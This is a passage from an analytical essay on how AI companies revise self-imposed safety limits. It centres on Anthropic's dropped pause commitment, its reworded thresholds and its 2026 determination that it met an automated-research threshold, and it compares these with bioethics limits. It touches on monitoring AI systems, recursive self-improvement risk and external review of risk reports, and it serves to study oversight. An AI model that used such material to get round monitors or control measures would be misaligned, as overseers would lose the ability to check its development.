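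Unreachable goals also made it tempting to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Karnofsky had felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he did not believe that the company had made any unreasonable judgements.

The evidence was also unlikely to persuade anyone outside the company. Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, it could not show that the risk was high either. Its models passed most of the quick tests, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time researchers finish such a trial, more powerful models are available. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky expected it to last a long time.

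Karnofsky thought that pausing alone in this zone would achieve little, because some competitors were close behind and would see a pause as an opportunity. Politicians and the public would probably think Anthropic was being alarmist. A pause could also make regulation less likely, since a company is more persuasive in proposing limits on everyone when it is ahead. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he did not think anyone could describe them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

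Only some of this was new. Anthropic could not have known how ambiguous the tests would be until it ran them. But Karnofsky had already doubted in 2023 that companies could protect their weights from governments if powerful AI arrived soon, and the people who designed these policies had discussed what to do about reckless competitors from the start. Anthropic changed its policy partly because it had learned something and partly because a drawback it had foreseen was getting closer. Changing a policy for the second reason is the kind of inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

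#### The escape clause it did not use

Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was probably imminent. The 2024 version extended it to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

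Anthropic never used the clause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the situation the company feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until it did, but staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow in the meantime. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't.

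These are fair objections, but the clause would have required Anthropic to admit the danger publicly when it lowered its safeguards. Anthropic avoided that admission by rewriting the policy first. The new risk reports partly restore the requirement, because Anthropic has promised to say in them when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky.

### Whether it was a promise

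Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to stick to the old policy merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the company's most persistent critics, called the policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. They complained instead that Anthropic had let people believe the policy was binding.

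Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold them to their commitments even if they were later tempted to abandon them. Some told him that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. Hubinger wrote in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He has since said that he was describing where the policy's lines were, and did not mean that Anthropic would never move them. That distinction would have been little help to someone deciding whether to work for the company.

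Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, wrote that the original text and many staff members' statements had made the commitments seem "much more ironclad" than he now thought sensible. He included himself among those who had acted poorly, and said that this "merits criticism".

The impression had practical consequences. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped with recruitment, but said it was meant to encourage regulation, with companies showing that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

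Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening was dishonourable. Mowshowitz answered that the expectation of public anger was what enforced the policy. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces hardly any penalty besides public anger. Asking people to be less angry therefore amounts to asking for a weaker penalty. He concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", which seems the right way to read any policy that its author can rewrite at will.

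Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They still worried that if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and released the model anyway, the report would get less attention than a pause. They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. And they thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes that no company can solve the problem alone.

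They also suggested promises that Anthropic could keep regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability level. Karnofsky's arguments do little to counter this suggestion. A minimum safety budget is achievable and easy to check, and applying it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous.

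Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed point at which development must stop, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### Two thresholds reworded

Anthropic kept changing its thresholds after February. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons originally covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapon had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, so the threshold covers more weapons. But the model must now be able to take the place of a leading specialist, from designing the weapon to releasing it. A model that merely saved an expert team half its time might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. In its change log, Anthropic explains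 only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is harder to follow. In February, it applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. By July, the baseline was the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI.

The choice of baseline can change the threshold substantially. Suppose that progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024 and then rose to 1.5 for reasons unrelated to AI tools. The threshold would be 2 units a year under the February wording and, if the faster period had lasted long enough to count, 3 under the July wording. Something like this may have happened. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 came from factors other than AI.

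Other parts of the new wording make the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic can now explicitly count expected progress as well as observed progress, and a model that could replace its whole research staff would meet the threshold even without any acceleration. The company described its April changes as "mostly clarificatory". Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that both definitions began as simple statements and have become more detailed. The added detail makes the definitions clearer, but it also changes what meets them.

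### The threshold that Anthropic met

Anthropic's view of the automated-research threshold changed over three months in documents written for different readers. A share prospectus is a document a company must file before selling shares to the public, and a system card describes a new model's abilities and risks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Anthropic has not met the threshold |
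| 26 October | Share prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | It has failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
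| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins with the policy changes since the previous report, including the two reworded thresholds. According to Webull, the report says that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. It rates the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests could no longer detect improvements. The summary also says that Anthropic had found a gap in its weapons classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. These classifiers are part of the ASL-3 safeguards that the company promises to maintain.

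#### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the published report in response.

METR read both the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would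 have been more informative than "less than two".

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public wording was probably true, but it left readers thinking that Anthropic was comfortably below a threshold that the company thought it might have passed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

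METR published a broader assessment the same day. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported its main finding, that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, so the true figure could be well below or well above a doubling. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

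The terms of these reviews have improved somewhat for reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their October review for METR, though it removed nothing. For METR's November reviews, Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

#### The determination

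On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based that determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is consistent with the previous day's system card, which was about a single model.

Acting on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because a benchmark shows that progress has sped up only after the faster research has happened. Anthropic had just admitted that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from describing forecasts for future models.

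Two days after the determination appeared, Zinner could find no announcement of it on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Securities law gave Anthropic a stronger reason than its own policy did to tell the public that it had met the policy's threshold. Investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of its prospectus, but nobody can sue it for failing to update a voluntary policy page.

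#### What it triggered

Under the policy, Anthropic plans several measures for this threshold:

- research projects aimed at unusually strong security
- complete records of critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats from people and from other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do
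- public risk reports on all of this, with external review

Most of these were already goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets that the company describes as non-binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the testing goal on 6 October, about three months early and five weeks before the determination. Meeting the threshold therefore mostly required Anthropic to continue work it had already planned.

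Anthropic's duty to get an external review may not have started. It applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has determined that it met the threshold because of models it expects to build, and says that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it. On a strict reading, the company has met the threshold but has no model that triggers the review, so the wording of the trigger does not cover the event it was written for. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic intends to get external reviews anyway.

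Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead probably doesn't apply either, since Mowshowitz finds METR's results consistent with OpenAI's statements about its own progress. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current.

The old policy would have required much more. Its highest threshold for automated research was a dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky understood that reaching it would require Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest once honesty had milder consequences, and within nine months it declared that it had met a threshold of this kind. That is some evidence for his view, though the approaching share sale is another possible explanation. Painter's worry fits the episode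 at least as well, because an event that was once supposed to stop development appeared in an amended filing and development continued.

#### The reactions

Some people thought the announcement was late. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

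Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes the response of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The institute published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race to recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised the company.

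The prospectus gave these critics some support. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the prospectus presents having AI improve AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The policy treats the start of the same process as a danger. Anthropic responds that the whole industry should slow down together, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September. That position is consistent, but it means that the company will keep working towards and past its own warning threshold until others agree to stop.

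### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower. The framework also covered persuasion, such as the use of a model to spread political falsehoods. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, replaced the four risk levels with two (High and Critical), and added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to less careful rivals.

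OpenAI made this change ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and for much the same reason. OpenAI's clause leaves its ordinary standard in place and requires the company to say so publicly whenever it departs from it, whereas Anthropic lowered its standard and so has less to depart from. OpenAI's approach makes a retreat easier for outsiders to see, provided the company admits to it.

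OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold and carried on, as Anthropic did two months later. But some of the requirements OpenAI has adopted since the Hugging Face breach are stricter. It accepted the extra computation needed to monitor all reinforcement learning on its most capable models, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This counts against the idea that no company can adopt a burdensome safeguard alone, although it took an embarrassing accident to make OpenAI do so.

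Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework, which dates from May 2024. The September 2025 version introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews, previously tied to public releases, to large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research. Google DeepMind says its own measures may depend on what others adopt. This statement is vaguer than OpenAI's clause and does not commit the company to announcing a departure.

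### Signs of a slope

The number of revisions is weak evidence about whether these limits are on a slippery slope. Anthropic made four revisions in the 29 months to February 2026 and four more in the next four and a half months. But most of the later ones were small, several gave outsiders or trustees more power, and AI was also advancing faster. The later changes also don't rely on earlier ones as precedents. Anthropic gave separate reasons for dropping the pause, and did not argue that it followed from turning the replication threshold into a checkpoint.

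The timing of the changes is more worrying. Anthropic dropped its promise to write the next level's tests shortly before they were due, and narrowed its security standard just before it took effect. It then removed a research threshold that it could barely rule out having reached. Each change had a defensible reason, but a company that revises its rules only when it needs to can usually find one. In Karnofsky's account, staff hoped that the next requirement would not apply soon and put off preparing for it, which is one sign of a slippery slope.

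The argument against acting alone has no obvious stopping point either. It applies to any safeguard that costs enough, however dangerous the model is. The ASL-3 safeguards have survived because Anthropic can afford them, but they still restrain the company, which blocks some requests that paying customers want answered. If a competitor without such safeguards began to take those customers, the same argument would support weakening the safeguards. Anthropic has promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do, so the best evidence of a slippery slope would be a future revision that made this promise conditional too.

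## How to write a limit that can be revised

British embryologists stop at day 14 partly because an inspector can check their records and a court can send them to prison. An AI company that stops at one of its own thresholds does so because its managers choose to. Some lessons from bioethics depend on conditions that AI companies don't share, so they need testing before anyone applies them to AI.

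### Where the comparison breaks down

The best features of the British system depend on having a regulator like the HFEA. No American agency licenses AI models on published criteria, so how the HFEA uses its discretion offers little guidance there yet. Heritable genome editing is closer to the American situation. He Jiankui worked under international statements that listed conditions without naming anyone to decide whether a project met them. An AI company that interprets its own policy has similar freedom, although it usually publishes much more than He Jiankui did.

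The stakes are also very different. In 2016, embryologists gave up a few days of data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a new base model while it improved protection against theft of the weights. The company warned investors that safety measures might slow it down against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay shows that a company will sometimes take a commercial risk for the sake of caution, but the embryologists' obedience is weak evidence of how much risk it will take. Trade agreements are a better guide, because governments that sign them face strong pressure from their own industries.

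AI limits based on risk are also easier to revise because evidence can settle whether a model helps novices make weapons, but not what people owe an embryo. A company with good evidence should therefore need less public deliberation to correct such a limit than Parliament needs to change a limit on embryo research. AI limits based on rights are closer to the embryo case.

The 14-day limit is least useful as a model for measurement. Anyone can count to 14, as Warnock said, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz notes that published estimates of the speedup rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.9 times within six weeks, partly because the later estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. Warnock's case for a simple number still applies to AI limits that forbid an act, such as letting a model order a nuclear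 launch. For limits on capability, the disputes over embryo models are a better guide because they also concern what a thing can do.

AI researchers have borrowed one precedent from biology. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles. One called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively. That principle set no threshold, and nobody had to obey it. The biologists' 1975 recommendations had more effect because the NIH turned them into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

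Critics of the original Asilomar meeting, including Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, objected that the scientists had decided which concerns were open for discussion. The objection applies at least as well to AI companies, which choose the risks their policies cover. Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, for instance, and OpenAI dropped persuasion. The biologists could also test the main hazard safely in mice, an advantage AI companies often lack.

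### Headroom and revision time

Whether people can revise a limit in time depends on its headroom and on how long a revision takes.

| Limit | Headroom | Time taken to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| British 14-day limit | About 25½ years | More than 10½ years so far, with no change in the law |
| British ban on altered embryos, as it affected mitochondrial donation | About 8 years | About 5 years, from the researchers' request to Parliament's vote |
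| US recombinant DNA guidelines | None, because scientists could already do the experiments | 2½ years to the first major relaxation |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold | 5 to 8½ months | About a year for the rewrite that introduced it |

People have to start revising a limit early enough to finish before anyone reaches it. For the 14-day limit, that meant starting by about 2005, when few people had reason to reopen the question. The debate instead began in 2016, when scientists were about to reach the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics completed its review more than ten years later, and Parliament has yet to act on it.

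Mitochondrial donation is the only one of the four cases in which the limit was revised before the technology was ready. In 2008 Parliament created the power to make an exception, and it used that power in 2015, nearly two years before the HFEA's experts thought the treatment was ready.

Anthropic published the threshold on 24 February 2026 and told investors on 10 November that it had met it. If Anthropic had started another revision on the day of publication, and that revision had taken a year like the last one, it would have finished three and a half months too late. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR considers plausible, the revision would have finished seven months too late.

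These figures depend on where the count starts. Anthropic first set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in March 2025, and counting from then gives more than 19 months of headroom, but the consequences of reaching it were new in February. Anthropic can make small changes quickly, and published its first rewording of the threshold after only 37 days. The one-year figure is how long Karnofsky spent pressing for a change in the policy's whole approach.

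Nobody knows the headroom in advance either. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

When headroom is shorter than revision time, people will reach the limit while its original text is still in force. They can obey a text they may think is wrong, ignore it, or rewrite it in a hurry. Speeding up every revision doesn't solve this, because a procedure fast enough to keep up with AI could also let a company drop a promise the week before it falls due.

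A better answer may be to give the limit several levels, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did. Those guidelines had no headroom, yet scientists could tolerate them for two and a half years because most experiments could go ahead under precautions. When people can keep working while they wait for a revision, those who set the limit are under much less pressure to change it than if it stopped everything.

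### What to put in the text

Whoever sets a limit should state the reason for it along with the number. People who think the 14-day limit marks the beginning of the nervous system, for example, will look at the wrong evidence when deciding whether to move it. But people can sometimes agree on a number only because they don't have to agree on the reason, as happened on Warnock's committee. A single official reason might have prevented that agreement, so the text of a limit may need to list several. New evidence will then affect some reasons but not others, which makes it harder to argue clearly about later revisions.

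People who remove a limit should normally replace it. After the ISSCR dropped its maximum for embryo culture, every major proposal restored one. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with reports and goals, which give outsiders more information than before but don't specify a point at which the company must stop. The exception is a limit on something that turns out to be harmless. The US government exempted some recombinant DNA experiments altogether, and inventing a new limit for them would have wasted time. Requiring a replacement also forces someone to justify a new number, possibly before there is much evidence for it.

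A limit should define what it covers by what a thing can do, because a definition based on how the thing was made will miss things made in other ways. Embryo models probably fall outside the British Act for this reason, and efficient AI models can fall outside a threshold based on training compute. But function is hard to test. The Dutch legal definition depends on whether a group of cells could grow into a human being, which nobody can ethically find out. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is also based on function, and the company has reworded it twice since February. A regulator can reduce the amount of testing by using a crude proxy, such as compute, only to decide which developers have to run the tests.

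### Who measures and who agrees

A company that will have to pay for safeguards if its model reaches a threshold should not measure the model itself. Nor should it control the people who do, whether through money or other means. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. METR had ten business days of access for its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

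Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sensible rules about who may review its risk reports. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The policy's weakness is that it requires these reviews only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

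Organizations with a stake in the outcome can produce good evidence. The NIH wanted recombinant DNA research to continue, yet it funded a mouse experiment whose results could have hurt its case. Independent review also has drawbacks, since outsiders need access to commercial secrets and few people have the expertise. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is little time to check a complicated argument, though it is long for a company that releases models every few weeks.

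Loosening a limit should be harder than tightening it, as it is under the British Act. This makes headroom less of a problem, because the fast procedure is available only for changes that nobody would make merely to escape a promise. The drawback is that limits that are too strict last longer. The American budget rider, for instance, has prevented trials of mitochondrial donation for a decade. Some changes also loosen a limit in one respect and tighten it in another, as Anthropic's May revision of its biological threshold did. The safest course is to treat a mixed change as a loosening, or to split it into two changes.

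Loosening a limit should also require notice and the consent of someone outside the organisation. Otherwise a change can go almost unnoticed, as South Africa's section on heritable editing did for five months. Anthropic's policy requires neither notice nor outside consent. Notice doesn't guarantee stability, as American universities learned from the 2024 policy on gain-of-function research. A notice period also lets competitors see what a company is planning, and an outside body with a veto may use it to bargain over something else.

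### Pending decisions, reviews and breaches

Nobody should be able to loosen a limit to settle a decision already pending under it. Outsiders can't tell whether a change made at that moment, such as Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard, was made for a good reason or a bad one.

Taken too far, this rule would prevent most revisions, because people rarely reconsider a limit until someone wants to cross it. The rule should therefore allow the debate but apply any new limit only to later decisions. This means the project that prompted the debate will sometimes have to obey a limit that everyone involved now thinks is mistaken.

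Review dates prevent a limit from lasting only because nobody has discussed it. A review can also strengthen a limit, as the 1995 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. But setting a date achieves little if nobody has to collect evidence for the review, as with the American rider. Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the limit.

A fixed review date can easily come too late for AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a policy framework on the speed of AI development that Anthropic scheduled in October. Anthropic then announced that it had met its speed threshold 66 days before the framework was due. A review should begin on a set date or when a model reaches the threshold, whichever comes first.

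Finally, people should decide how to respond to a breach before one happens. Scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans had no international body to tell. China and OpenAI both wrote stricter rules after their scandals, so a strong response doesn't require preparation, but those rules came too late to prevent the harm.

A less dramatic case shows how a breach can lead to a weaker rule. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed several small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for reporting them, but it dealt with these two by relaxing the rules it had broken. Its current policy protects employees who report violations and gives the board quarterly updates. If a violation involves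 a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

Harsh penalties for breaches can encourage people to hide them, so a rule should set lighter penalties for companies that report their own breaches than for those that wait for someone else to find them.

### A worked clause

The clause below applies these rules to a common threshold, the point at which a model could help untrained people make a biological weapon. The figures are illustrative. "Trustees" means a group like Anthropic's trust, and the company neither employs nor appoints the panel's members.

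1. The purpose of this limit is to stop people without specialist training from using AI to make a weapon that could kill thousands.
2. It covers any AI system the company offers to the public, with whatever tools users can attach to it, and however the company trained it.
3. A system counts as having reached the threshold unless outside testers can rule out that it raises novices' success rate on harmless substitute laboratory tasks by ten percentage points or more.
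4. The company will not release a system that has reached the threshold until outside testers find that determined users can't reliably get this help from it.
5. The trustees choose the testers and pay them from money the company hands over a year in advance. The company may remove dangerous details and trade secrets from a report, but not its conclusions.
6. The company may tighten this limit at any time.
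7. To loosen it, the company must publish the new text, its reasons and its evidence 90 days ahead, and get the consent of the trustees and the panel. The new text must contain a threshold and a consequence. A change that tightens one part and loosens another counts as loosening.
8. A looser limit does not apply to a system whose tests began before the change took effect.
9. The trustees and the panel review the limit every six months. They also start a review within 30 days if a system reaches the threshold or the testers report that their tests no longer work. The limit stays in force during a review.
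10. Anyone may report a breach to the panel. After a breach, the company withdraws the system until it complies and publishes an account within 30 days. It may not loosen the limit for a year, or for six months if it reported the breach itself.

Item 3 matters most. Suppose that 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 7 of 30 succeed with it. The rise is 13 points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 32. The testers can't rule out a rise of ten points, so the system has reached the threshold. If 30 of 300 novices in a larger trial succeed without the model and 33 of 300 with it, the plausible range is from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. The testers can then rule out a rise of ten, and the company can release the system without special safeguards. Weak evidence therefore leads to more caution. Most companies would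 probably build the safeguards rather than pay for a large trial.

#### New evidence shows that the threshold was too low

Suppose a long study finds that novices who do well on the substitute tasks still fail at the hardest steps of making a real weapon. The company decides that a 10-point rise isn't dangerous and proposes a limit of 20 points instead. It publishes its proposal on 1 April, so the change can't take effect before 30 June. The trustees and the panel check the study against the purpose in item 1 and agree to the change.

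A system whose tests began in May still has to meet the old limit, even though the company was right, while one whose tests begin in July only has to meet the new limit. The company could exploit this by postponing its tests, but it would have to wait out the notice period and would still need consent.

#### A rival passes the threshold without safeguards

A competitor releases a system that gives novices the same help and does nothing to block dangerous requests. The company's safeguards sometimes block legitimate biologists, some of whom switch to the competitor.

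The clause has no automatic exception for a competitor's release. The company can propose a looser limit, but it has to explain publicly why its safeguards no longer serve their purpose. The panel's answer should depend on how the competitor released its model. If anyone can download the model and run it privately, the company's safeguards may now prevent very little, and the panel could reasonably accept weaker ones. If the competitor runs the model as an online service, a government could still force it to withdraw the model or add safeguards. Dropping the company's safeguards would then leave two dangerous services instead of one.

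OpenAI's existing policy also requires a public admission before the company adjusts its safeguards for this reason. The clause adds a 90-day wait and requires the agreement of people who don't work for the company. The company could lose customers as a result, and one with less money might not survive the wait.

#### The company wants relief just before a release

The company plans to release a system on 1 June. In mid-May, the testers report that they can't rule out a ten-point rise, and the safeguards fail against skilled attackers. Executives argue that the threshold was always too strict.

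They may be right, but under item 8, changing the threshold won't help this system. They can pay for a larger trial, improve the safeguards or delay the release. They can also propose a new threshold for the next system, and a good argument for it will still hold in August. The likely result is a delay of weeks or months. A company that can't tolerate this should not adopt the clause, and everyone is better off learning that before the company has used the clause to win their trust.

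### Objections

One objection is that a voluntary rule can't bind the people who wrote it. The board that adopts this clause could delete all ten items at its next meeting, including the ones that govern deletion. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in this way, and no wording can prevent that.

But a company can put the clause somewhere it doesn't fully control, such as the framework it has to follow under California's SB 53. The state could then penalise the company for ignoring the clause while it was in force. The company could still change the framework, and a court might not enforce a notice period the company had set for itself. A contract with the outside panel might be stronger, and a statute would be stronger still.

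Companies sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Less than a year earlier, Karnofsky had argued that pausing alone would probably achieve little. The announcement is good evidence that a leading company can afford to hold back a product.

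The pause is weaker evidence for voluntary rules. Nothing in Anthropic's published policy appears to have required it, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. The pause also covers general release, whereas the threshold Anthropic met in November concerns research inside the company, which can continue with unreleased models. With a written clause, outsiders would at least have known what had to happen before releases resumed.

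A different objection is that strict procedures reward companies for not finding danger. If a positive result causes months of delay, managers will prefer easy tests, hopeful interpretations and cursory searches. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

The clause reduces the problem by reversing the burden of proof. A company that doesn't test its system is presumed to have reached the threshold, and a small or careless trial isn't enough to overturn that presumption. Outside testers also have less to lose from an unwelcome result than the company does. Some pressure would remain, because executives could lobby the trustees to choose friendlier testers or argue that the substitute tasks are too easy.

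Reversing the burden works here because the consequence is mild. Several companies already have safeguards against misuse in biology, and adding them to a harmless model mainly inconveniences some users. For automated research, the equivalent consequence might be to stop developing new models for years. If a company had to do that whenever it couldn't prove its research was safe, it would have a very strong reason to influence the testers or abandon the clause. It would be better to start with smaller steps. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, a speedup of 1.5 times could require a company to commission an outside review and keep complete records of its AI research. The company would then have better evidence for the harder decision at 2 times, and some practice at admitting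 that it had crossed a line.
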